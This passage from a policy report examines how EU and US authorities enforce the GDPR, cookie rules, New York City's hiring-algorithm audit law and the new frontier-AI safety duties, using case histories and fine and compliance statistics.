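4. If one objects, Ireland either revises the draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB, the board on which the heads of the national authorities sit.
5. The Board normally has one month to settle the dispute, or two if it extends the deadline. Ireland must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's binding one.
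6. The company can challenge the Irish decision in the Irish courts and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court.

The Board has more time in practice than its deadline suggests. Its staff first check that the file is complete, which has taken about six weeks on average (EDPB, 2023).

Few cases reach the Board as disputes. Between May 2018 and November 2023, lead authorities issued 1,436 draft decisions, including 382 from Ireland, and the Board settled nine disputes. Authorities can also agree to leave a case with purely local effects to the authority that received it, but they had started that procedure only 107 times.

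### One case from 2018 to 2026

Shortly before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, Meta changed the terms people had to accept to use Facebook and Instagram. It argued that the new terms were a contract, that it had to use people's data for personalised advertising to perform that contract, and that it therefore did not need their consent. noyb complained as soon as the law applied.

The Irish authority circulated a draft decision on Facebook in October 2021, more than three years after the GDPR took effect. As Zhou (2025) recounts in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, the draft accepted Meta's argument. Other authorities objected that this "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument". The European Data Protection Board sided with them in December 2022, and Ireland fined Meta €390 million in January 2023.

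After the fine, Meta asked the General Court to annul the Board's decisions, and the annual report of the EDPB (2026) lists those challenges as still pending. The Irish authority also sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, but lost in January 2025. In late 2023 the Board issued an urgent decision on Meta's advertising, which by then relied partly on a different legal ground, the company's legitimate interests. Meta is challenging that decision too.

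A case about WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, shows how long the last step can take. The Irish authority began investigating what WhatsApp told its users in late 2018 and fined it €225 million in September 2021, after the Board settled a dispute over the draft decision. The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge to the Board's decision. In February 2026, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) overturned that refusal and sent the case back to the General Court. By then, more than seven years after the investigation began, the General Court had still not considered whether WhatsApp broke the law.

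A third case went much faster. In 2018, noyb complained that Google was forcing people to accept its new policies, alongside its complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. noyb reports that the French authority fined Google €50 million in 2019, while the other three complaints took years. France did not have to use the one-stop shop, because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the processing. The difference in speed could therefore reflect the shorter procedure as much as a more determined authority.

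### What the Commission's figures show

The European Commission's 2024 report gives the fullest EU-wide comparison. Data protection authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year, and by late 2023 they had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland had imposed two-thirds of that total, €2.8 billion. Luxembourg came second with €746 million, nearly all of it from one fine against Amazon.

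The average fine was about €630,000, but this figure is misleading because the average outside Ireland and Luxembourg was only about €100,000. A few very large cases therefore determine which countries look strict in rankings by the value of fines.

Fine counts are also hard to compare because countries differ in population. Germany imposed 2,106 fines and Liechtenstein three, but Germany has about 84 million inhabitants and Liechtenstein about 40,000. That is 25 fines per million people in Germany and 75 in Liechtenstein. Three fines are too few for a reliable rate, but they aren't evidence that Liechtenstein is lax. The German figure also includes fines from both federal and regional authorities.

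The gap between Germany and the Netherlands is harder to dismiss. In 2022 the German authorities took about 39 corrective decisions per million people, and the Dutch authority took about one. Some of these decisions end long investigations and others are brief reprimands, so the counts do not measure how much work was done. Still, record-keeping would have to differ enormously to explain the whole fortyfold gap. The comparison does not include Ireland.

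Fines are less concentrated in more recent figures. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts total fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, of which Ireland imposed €4.04 billion, or 57%. France is now second with €1.1 billion, although that includes some fines under separate rules on cookies. The survey also covers the United Kingdom and counts only public fines, some of which companies have had overturned on appeal.

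In 2025 the national authorities imposed fines of about €1.15 billion. Ireland accounted for €530.8 million of that, according to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026). Ireland imposed only four fines that year, and almost all of its total came from one, a €530 million fine against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China. TikTok is appealing, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*.

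In 2025, the authorities also registered 414 new cross-border cases, up from 350 in 2024, and reached 572 final decisions through the one-stop shop.

### Do only 1.3% of cases end in a fine?

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated that 1.3% of the cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. It counted both complaints and investigations that the authorities had opened themselves. The Commission's rounded figures allow a check. If *F* is the number of fines, *C* the number of complaints and *I* the number of the authorities' own investigations, the share is

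*F* / (*C* + *I*)

At 100,000 complaints a year for five and a half years, there would be 550,000 complaints. Adding the 20,000 investigations makes 570,000, and 6,680 is about 1.2% of that, so noyb's figure is arithmetically sound.

The 1.3% fine rate is a weaker guide to how often companies get away with breaking the law, because many complaints are unfounded and one fine can cover hundreds of complaints about the same practice. Suppose, for illustration, that only one case in five involved a real breach. Authorities would then have fined 6.5% of the breaches rather than 1.3%, which is still a small minority.

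noyb also compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there. A speed camera measures the offence by itself, whereas most data protection cases need an investigation. The comparison works better for ignored access requests, since the authority often needs to check little more than whether the company replied in time.

The share of cases that end in a fine varies widely between countries. By noyb's count, Slovakia imposed fines in 6.84% of cases, France in 0.10% and the Netherlands in 0.03%. Ireland, which imposes the largest fines in Europe, imposed them in only 0.26% of cases.

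### Where the companies are

Where big technology companies are based explains the differences in total fines well. DLA Piper found that Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest fines, and that nine of the ten were against big technology companies. The maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so even a strict country could hardly reach such large totals without these companies.

A company's location also makes people across the EU dependent on one authority. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *2023 DPA report* found that 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland concerned just eight companies. If the Irish authority is slow, a complainant in Vienna has to wait as long as one in Dublin. Zhou contrasts this with the AI Act, which puts a central EU office in charge of general-purpose AI models.

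Some evidence suggests that Ireland was more lenient than other authorities wanted. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association* reports the ICCL's finding that the Board had overturned 75% of Ireland's decisions on violations in EU-wide cases. The Board told the lead authority to change its draft in all nine disputes it had settled by late 2023. Those nine disputes don't show how often drafts are wrong, because drafts that everyone accepts never reach the Board.

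The conflict has since died down. The Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, and sees this as a sign of growing consensus. Ireland may have started writing stricter drafts, or other authorities may have become more reluctant to object. The TikTok fine favours the first explanation, but it is only one case.

### Staff and complaints

Most authorities say they lack resources. Only five told the Board that they had enough staff, and 57% felt poorly equipped for cross-border cooperation. Many also object that they must handle every complaint, however trivial, and that dissatisfied complainants can take them to court. They say this leaves too little time for their own investigations, which can uncover breaches that nobody has noticed.

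If staffing or complaint numbers explained the uneven enforcement, authorities with more staff and fewer complaints should take more corrective decisions. Figures from the European Commission and the EDPB allow a rough test of this in the five countries with the most complaints in 2022.

| Country | Staff | Complaints | Complaints per staff member | Corrective decisions | Corrective decisions per 100 staff |
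|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,046 | 32,300 | 31 | 3,261 | 312 |
| Italy | 148 | 30,880 | 209 | 222 | 150 |
| Spain | 218 | 15,128 | 69 | 774 | 355 |
| Netherlands | 174 | 13,133 | 76 | 17 | 10 |
| France | 270 | 12,193 | 45 | 178 | 66 |

Spain and the Netherlands had similar numbers of complaints per employee, but Spain took about 36 times as many corrective decisions per employee. Italy had by far the most complaints per employee and still took 15 times as many decisions per employee as the Netherlands. The staff figures include people with other duties, and countries may not define a complaint in the same way, but neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result.

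Changes over time support the same conclusion. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% between 2020 and 2024, but noyb found no significant increase in fines. noyb adds that the authority cost almost €37 million in 2023 and imposed only €1.98 million in fines. This comparison is weaker evidence, since an authority that persuaded every company to obey would impose no fines.

More staff may still help with large cases, which need technical specialists that authorities struggle to recruit. Ireland's authority grew from 145 staff in 2020 to 260 in 2024, and it issued its largest fines in those years. But the Meta fines also came after the Board intervened, so the growth in staff was at most part of the cause.

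The authorities' descriptions of their work give some support to the claim that complaints crowd out investigations, but the numbers give it little. Hungary had opened 3,332 investigations of its own by late 2023 with about 120 staff, while France had opened 1,571 with more than twice the staff, though Hungary may count smaller inquiries as investigations. The Commission replies that the authorities are free to decide how to divide their resources, and that some already save time by automating work or grouping similar complaints.

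### Procedure, lawsuits and political will

Some of the differences come from national law. Danish law leaves GDPR fines to the courts, so Denmark's data protection authority imposes none. Slovenia's authority could not impose GDPR fines until the country passed the necessary law in 2023, and the Czech authority cannot fine public bodies. Amicable settlement, in which the complainant accepts a solution and the authority closes the case, is not available in every country.

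Differing procedures also hinder cooperation. The GDPR lets authorities run joint investigations, but by late 2023 they had begun only five joint operations. Austria's authority pointed out that its national law has no provision for them. Authorities also still interpret central concepts of the GDPR differently. For example, those in three countries each require a different legal basis for using data in clinical trials.

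National law explains only part of the unevenness, because authorities with similar powers choose to use them differently. The law firm CMS describes the Swedish authority as one that prefers to advise, warn or reprimand before it fines, while others fine directly. Spain imposes many fines, but its average fine is much lower than in most other countries.

Lawsuits are expensive and slow. Luxembourg fined Amazon in 2021, and a court upheld the fine only in March 2025. The European Data Protection Board was a party in 15 court cases in 2025, most of them attempts to overturn its binding decisions. An authority might therefore prefer a modest settlement to a large fine that it must defend for years.

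However, there is little evidence that this fear shapes decisions. In Romania, organisations challenged all 26 infringement decisions that the authority reported, yet GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* names Romania among the countries that imposed many fines that year. Only 23% of Dutch decisions were challenged, yet the Netherlands imposes very few fines. Challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, at 39%. Courts across the EU mostly objected to procedural mistakes or to the fine itself, which gives authorities a reason to work carefully but not to avoid cases. Litigation probably explains delay better than it explains the differences between countries.

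noyb blames a lack of political will to confront technology companies. It attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023, or almost 40%, to its own litigation. It also says the Irish authority fined Meta almost €1.6 billion in noyb's two biggest cases only after the Board had intervened. If that is right, some of the largest penalties depended on a persistent complainant, much as the most effective access requests did.

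But the same facts could also reflect an honest disagreement about the law. The Irish authority defended its reading of the GDPR against the other authorities and fought the Board over its powers in court, which a regulator that only wanted to avoid trouble would be unlikely to do. According to the Commission's report, most authorities work independently of their governments, though the Commission has opened proceedings against Belgium over its authority's independence. Internal records showing that an authority had dropped a strong case for political reasons would be better evidence of reluctance, but the published statistics contain no such evidence.

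### Can a settlement be better than a fine?

Authorities reply to critics that fines are only one way to resolve a case. Over 20,000 complaints have ended in an amicable settlement, most commonly in Austria, Hungary, Luxembourg and Ireland. Authorities can also order a company to answer a request, delete data or stop a practice. Someone who only wants a copy of their file may be better served by a settlement or order that gets them the file than by a fine, which goes to the state. Half of the complaints that Ireland closes take three months or less.

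The national figures for 2022 add up to about 6,700 corrective decisions. The five countries in the table alone received more than 103,000 complaints that year, so there were at most 6.5 corrective decisions for every 100 complaints. Settlements since 2018 amount to roughly four for every 100 complaints. Together, these outcomes seem to cover only about one complaint in ten. Authorities say that most complaints are trivial or unfounded. That would account for many of the rest, but nobody has published an EU-wide breakdown to confirm it.

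Settlements are also less suitable when a practice affects many people. If Marta gets her data and withdraws her complaint, the company can keep ignoring everyone else. The ICCL found that Ireland resolved 83% of its cross-border complaints by settlement, and argues that this goes against the Board's guidelines, which advise against settlement for repeat offenders and for problems likely to affect many people.

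Data protection professionals tend to think that a fine influences more companies than the one fined. In a noyb survey, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that even fines against other organisations had an influence. The survey measured opinions, not what companies did, but the respondents see how companies make such decisions.

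### What changes in April 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It came into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only to complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* explains. The Meta and WhatsApp cases will therefore continue under the old rules.

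A complaint will have to contain the same information wherever a person files it. The authority that receives it must assess it quickly and pass it to the lead authority. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* adds that authorities will be able to close a complaint early if the violation has already stopped, unless the complainant objects. Early closure could clear many simple cases, such as late answers to access requests. It could also let a company ignore people until they complain and then avoid a decision by answering the few who do.

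The regulation also sets deadlines. In June 2025, Parliament and the member states agreed on 15 months for an ordinary investigation and up to 12 more for the most complex ones. Ireland took about 40 months to produce its draft on Facebook, so the 27-month maximum would have saved about a year. But authorities may lack the staff to meet the deadlines, and time pressure may lead them to take on fewer difficult questions.

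The regulation does not cover purely domestic cases, so it will not directly address how rarely some authorities penalise companies in their own country. Infrequent domestic penalties probably explain a large part of the difference between the Netherlands and Germany. The regulation also leaves the lead role with the authority where the company has its main establishment, and it does not specify when that authority should impose a fine.

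A cross-border complaint lodged in April 2027 may not produce a draft decision until mid-2028, or mid-2029 if the case is complex. Even then, the other authorities can object and the company can go to court.

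## Do companies follow duties that no individual has to invoke?

Companies meet standing duties, which no individual has to invoke, more reliably in form than in substance. They report about 160,000 data breaches a year to European authorities, and most large websites show a cookie notice, but most of the notices that researchers have tested broke the law. In New York City, about 5% of the employers in one study had published the bias audit that the city requires for hiring algorithms, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the others were required to publish one. Most AI safety obligations are also standing duties.

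### Reporting data breaches

Organisations regularly report data breaches under the GDPR's 72-hour rule. They filed about 160,000 reports in the first 20 months, according to Research Live's *160,000 data breaches reported under GDPR*, and now file about as many in a single year. DLA Piper puts the average at 443 a day in the year to January 2026, up from 363 the year before. These are estimates, because some countries publish no figures and others supplied data for only part of the year.

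A rising total does not show that companies are becoming more honest. The number of reports is

*b* × *d* × *r* + *u*

where *b* is the number of breaches serious enough to report, *d* the share that companies discover, *r* the share of those that they report, and *u* the number of reports about incidents that did not need one. Only the total is public. When it rose only slightly, from 335 a day to 363, DLA Piper (2025) suggested that companies were growing wary of reporting because a report can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. A year later the total jumped by 22%, although fines had not fallen, and the firm pointed to cyberattacks and new reporting laws instead. Either explanation could be right, but the totals can't confirm them.

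Breach reporting differs too much between countries for the number of breaches alone to explain it. By January 2020 the Dutch authority had received 40,647 reports, the German authorities 37,636 and the British one 22,181. Per inhabitant, the Netherlands had about five times as many as Germany and seven times as many as the United Kingdom. *Data breach notification*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, counts fewer than 200 reports per 100,000 firms in Italy, Spain and Romania between May 2018 and November 2019. Many firms in those countries are very small and have little data to lose, but other firms must have missed breaches or kept quiet about them.

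The Netherlands may have had the most breach reports per inhabitant because its companies had more practice at reporting. Dutch law had required breach reports since 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied. Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the pattern, since in 2022 the Dutch authority took very few corrective decisions while the Spanish one took many. Strict enforcement may even discourage reports.

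Even in the Netherlands, companies reported far fewer breaches than expected. In 2014, Dutch lawmakers predicted about 66,000 reports a year, though they later thought this a little high. IAPP (2019) notes that only 20,881 arrived and concludes that companies were probably still under-reporting. Some of these reports were unnecessary, because the older Dutch law could count a security weakness as a breach if the company could not rule one out. Careful companies may therefore report too much while others report nothing.

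Each company judges for itself whether a breach is risky enough to report. DLA Piper describes authorities as "inundated" with reports. IAPP's *Benchmarking for GDPR* estimates that about 17% of incidents involving personal data need reporting after a proper risk assessment, with about 4% carrying a lower risk and 13% a high one. If the same proportions held across Europe, the high-risk threshold in the Digital Omnibus would cut reports from 443 a day to about 340, roughly the level of two years earlier. The drop would be larger if many current reports concern incidents with no real risk.

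A company that doesn't report a data breach may still be found out, because attackers may publish the stolen data or customers may trace a fraud back to the company. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The GDPR also requires companies to record every breach, including those they decide not to report, so that an authority can check those decisions later.

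These numbers do not measure whether the reports protect anyone. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, argue that measures of compliance capture only part of a data protection law's effect. A breach report is useful if it leads a company to fix the weakness or warn its customers, but the totals do not record whether either happened.

### Cookie notices

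Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get consent before they store non-essential cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. The GDPR tightened the definition of consent, and in 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

Websites responded to the GDPR with cookie notices. Degeling and colleagues found in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019) that 62% of popular websites in the EU displayed one soon after the regulation began to apply. These notices have since become hard to avoid.

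Few websites in a 2020 study offered the choice that the law requires. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% met three minimum requirements: people had to agree actively, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. In a related experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Websites that earn money from tracking therefore had a financial reason to make refusing harder.

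Some websites also ignored people's answers to cookie notices. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested 560 European websites that used the advertising industry's common consent standard and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. A few recorded consent from people who had refused. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) used software to click through the notices on 97,000 websites. Of the sites that let people refuse, 65.4% probably collected data from people who had refused. This is an estimate because the software could misjudge a cookie's purpose, but the software would have to be wrong very often to change the conclusion.

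Outside pressure improved the parts of cookie consent that visitors can see. In 2021, noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. They corrected 42% of the violations within a month, though 82% of the companies still broke the rules in some way. After the French authority announced a €150 million fine in January 2022, Google gave Europeans a button to refuse all cookies at once. Any visitor can notice a missing refusal button, but finding a cookie that a website sets after a refusal takes a technical test.

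### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that the tool will assess them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

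The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can comply by publishing it.

The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software but give its scores different weight, the law may cover only one of them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. Applicants have no formal way to challenge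 the decision.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen mostly because they had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

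The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law, so even employers that accepted that the law applied to them often did only part of what it required.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other 95% broke the law. An employer may have published nothing because it uses no such software, because it decided that its software falls outside the definition, or because it ignored the law. They call this *null compliance*: outsiders cannot tell a company that has no duty from one that is neglecting it. If *s* is the share of employers the law covers, the compliance rate for publishing audits is

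0.052 / *s*

If the law covered 6% of the employers with New York jobs, 87% of the covered employers would have complied, but if it covered half, only about 10% would have. Nobody knows the share it covered, although surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread.

The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. The law therefore changed at least one company's conduct in a way that a count of published audits would not show.

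Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because people who work in the auditing industry said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the researchers' early searches had published ratios below 0.8 and later removed the report, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

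An employer whose audit shows a bad result has good reason to hide it, because an applicant could use the audit as evidence in a discrimination case. The researchers calculate that staying silent costs at most $547,500 a year in penalties. If the chance of a penalty were 1%, the expected cost would be no more than $5,475, which is trivial compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

### Why hardly anyone complained

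In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the city had received "very few" complaints. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the number as two.

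Part of the problem was the complaint system. When the state's auditors called the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The website did not clearly explain how to complain about hiring software. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

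However, better telephone routing would not have produced many more complaints, because applicants who receive no notice have no sign that software assessed their applications and so cannot take even the first step from an injury to a dispute. Local Law 144 imposes a standing duty, but the city enforced it mainly in response to complaints. In practice, it worked much like a right that individuals must invoke, and the people it protects had little chance of invoking it.

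The city checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of those who did them, the data and the publication of results. The city had chosen the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits, so its review missed the companies most likely to be ignoring the law.

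Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach". Wright and colleagues believed that the department also lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors disagreed and criticised it for rarely using that power.

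After the audit, the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, staff training and closer reviews of published audits. But it refused to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the auditors had found. The city saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find any with so few complaints and no search for companies that had published nothing.

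The city's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a data analysis division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* also describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

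### When procedures pass for compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory, usually called *symbolic compliance*, of how a company can satisfy a law without achieving its purpose. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other firms until they became normal. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked, so companies helped define what the law required of them.

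Edelman and colleagues' *When Organizations Rule* (2011) tested the last step on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such procedures increasingly often. In 1998 the Supreme Court went further and gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care, for instance by setting up a complaint procedure, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use that procedure.

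The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), arguing that vague legal standards leave company lawyers, privacy officers and software suppliers to decide what compliance means. They tend to choose measures that are easy to document, such as policies, training and impact assessments. Much of Waldman's evidence comes from interviews with these people, so it shows how this kind of compliance arises but not how common it is.

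The theory fits the cases above only in part. It fits the city's review of the 32 companies, which accepted almost every published audit it examined. European authorities were less accepting of cookie notices. An advertising association, IAB Europe, had written the consent standard that Matte, Bielova and Santos tested, and many websites treated it as a way to comply. In 2022 the Belgian authority ruled that the standard broke the GDPR. The theory also does not explain the employers that published nothing, because they did not even produce the symbol.

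Procedures can also change how companies handle data. For *It may be a pain in the backside but*, Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021) interviewed 14 senior executives at six companies in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The executives said the threat of fines had made their companies more careful with data, and that the GDPR had given privacy staff power inside the business. By their accounts, the companies had also modernised their systems and improved their security, though to varying degrees. The sample is tiny, and executives have reasons to describe their own companies favourably. But those interviewed also complained about costs and bureaucracy, so they were not simply praising the law.

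Outside measurements provide some evidence that companies follow these duties. Demirer and colleagues (*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. They estimate that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less. Some of that data may have been harmless or useful, but companies that only produced paperwork would not have reduced their storage.

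Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity procedures worked. Employers that made specific staff or a committee responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training did little. If privacy is similar, an officer who can delay a product launch will achieve more than an annual online course, although a company can report both as compliance.

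### What the duties that were met have in common

How easily an outsider can detect a violation better explains which duties companies follow than how much complying can hurt them. Companies file 160,000 breach reports a year, even though a report can lead to an investigation and compensation claims.

| Duty | How a failure can come to light | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious breach | Attackers, customers or suppliers reveal it | Many reports, with large national gaps |
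| Show a cookie notice | Anyone visits the website | Widely met |
| Respect a refusal of cookies | Someone tests the website with software | Often broken |
| Publish a bias audit | An insider reveals how the employer uses its software | Few audits, true rate unknown |

The two cookie duties are the most useful to compare because they apply to the same websites under the same authorities. Websites usually show a cookie notice, which visitors can check, but often fail to respect a refusal, which visitors cannot check. Cost may explain part of this difference, because respecting a refusal also reduces a website's advertising income, while a notice costs little.

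The risk of detection is also not enough on its own to make companies report breaches. A hidden breach can come to light as easily in Spain as in the Netherlands, yet Dutch organisations reported far more breaches. Companies need to recognise that the duty applies to them and have someone responsible for carrying it out. Dutch companies had had longer to arrange this.

Another weakness of Local Law 144 was that employers could decide privately that it did not cover them. Companies also decide for themselves whether to report a breach, but they must keep a record that an authority can inspect. If New York had similarly required employers to register their hiring software and explain why they considered it exempt, the city would have had a list to check.

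A related Connecticut law will apply from October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, it requires employers to tell applicants and staff about automated tools but does not require bias audits. The duty applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and employers will again be the first to judge whether it is.

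## What does the law ask of frontier AI developers, and who can act on a breach?

The largest AI developers must assess severe risks from their models, write down how they manage those risks, and report serious incidents to an authority. These duties come from the EU's AI Act and a Californian law. The Californian law has been in force since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nearly all of these duties are standing duties, and none of the three laws lets a member of the public sue a developer for a breach. Enforcement therefore depends on the Commission and two state attorneys general. A White House accord of September 2026 adds an unenforceable promise of outside audits.

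### Which companies the laws cover

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Any company that offers one in the EU has duties under Article 53, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models to the group.

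The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds. It gained them in March 2026, when the governor signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under Article 55 but under neither state law.

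Both state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

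Developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report on each frontier model and report critical safety incidents. But New York's penalty clause covers only large developers, and the law firm ZwillGen describes California's penalties the same way. A smaller company could apparently ignore both duties without risking a fine under either law.

### What developers have to write, test and protect

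A large developer in California or New York must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company sets the danger levels and chooses the safeguards itself. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, which gives developers a reason to promise little or make vague promises. They can also weaken the framework later, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law requires an authority to approve the change.

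When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

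Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not mention a safety framework. That comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025 to spell out these general duties. Under the Code, developers write a safety framework for the company and a safety report for each model, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can cite it as evidence that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse must show compliance in some other way.

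| Duty | Who must act | What triggers it | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers (California, New York); Code signatories with systemic-risk models (EU) | Having a covered model; at least yearly review in the two states | They can see that a document is missing, but rarely that a company ignores it |
| Model report | Frontier developers (California, New York); Code signatories (EU) | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Yes in the two states; the full EU report goes to the AI Office |
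| Risk assessment | Large developers (California, New York); developers of systemic-risk models (EU) | Release; also every three months for internal use in the two states | Partly for released models, no for internal use |
| Incident report | Frontier developers (California, New York); developers of systemic-risk models (EU) | A serious incident, as each law defines it | Only if the incident becomes known |
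| Security | Large developers, under their own frameworks (California, New York); developers of systemic-risk models (EU) | Applies continuously | Usually only after a theft or leak |
| Training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models (EU); generative AI developers (California, under a separate law) | Release | They can see that it is missing, but not whether it is accurate |
| Whistleblower protection | Frontier developers (California); employers (EU) | An employee reports a danger or violation | Only if the employee speaks out |
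| Outside audit | Signatories of the White House Accord; Code signatories in many cases | Accord deadline of 31 December 2026; model release under the Code | They may learn of the hiring, but not necessarily of the findings |

Some of the riskiest uses of a model may come before its release, when only the developer's staff have access. Both state laws therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the authority has to agree to it. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check them or tell whether one is late.

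### What counts as an incident

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time in New York by delaying its formal conclusion. Both states require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

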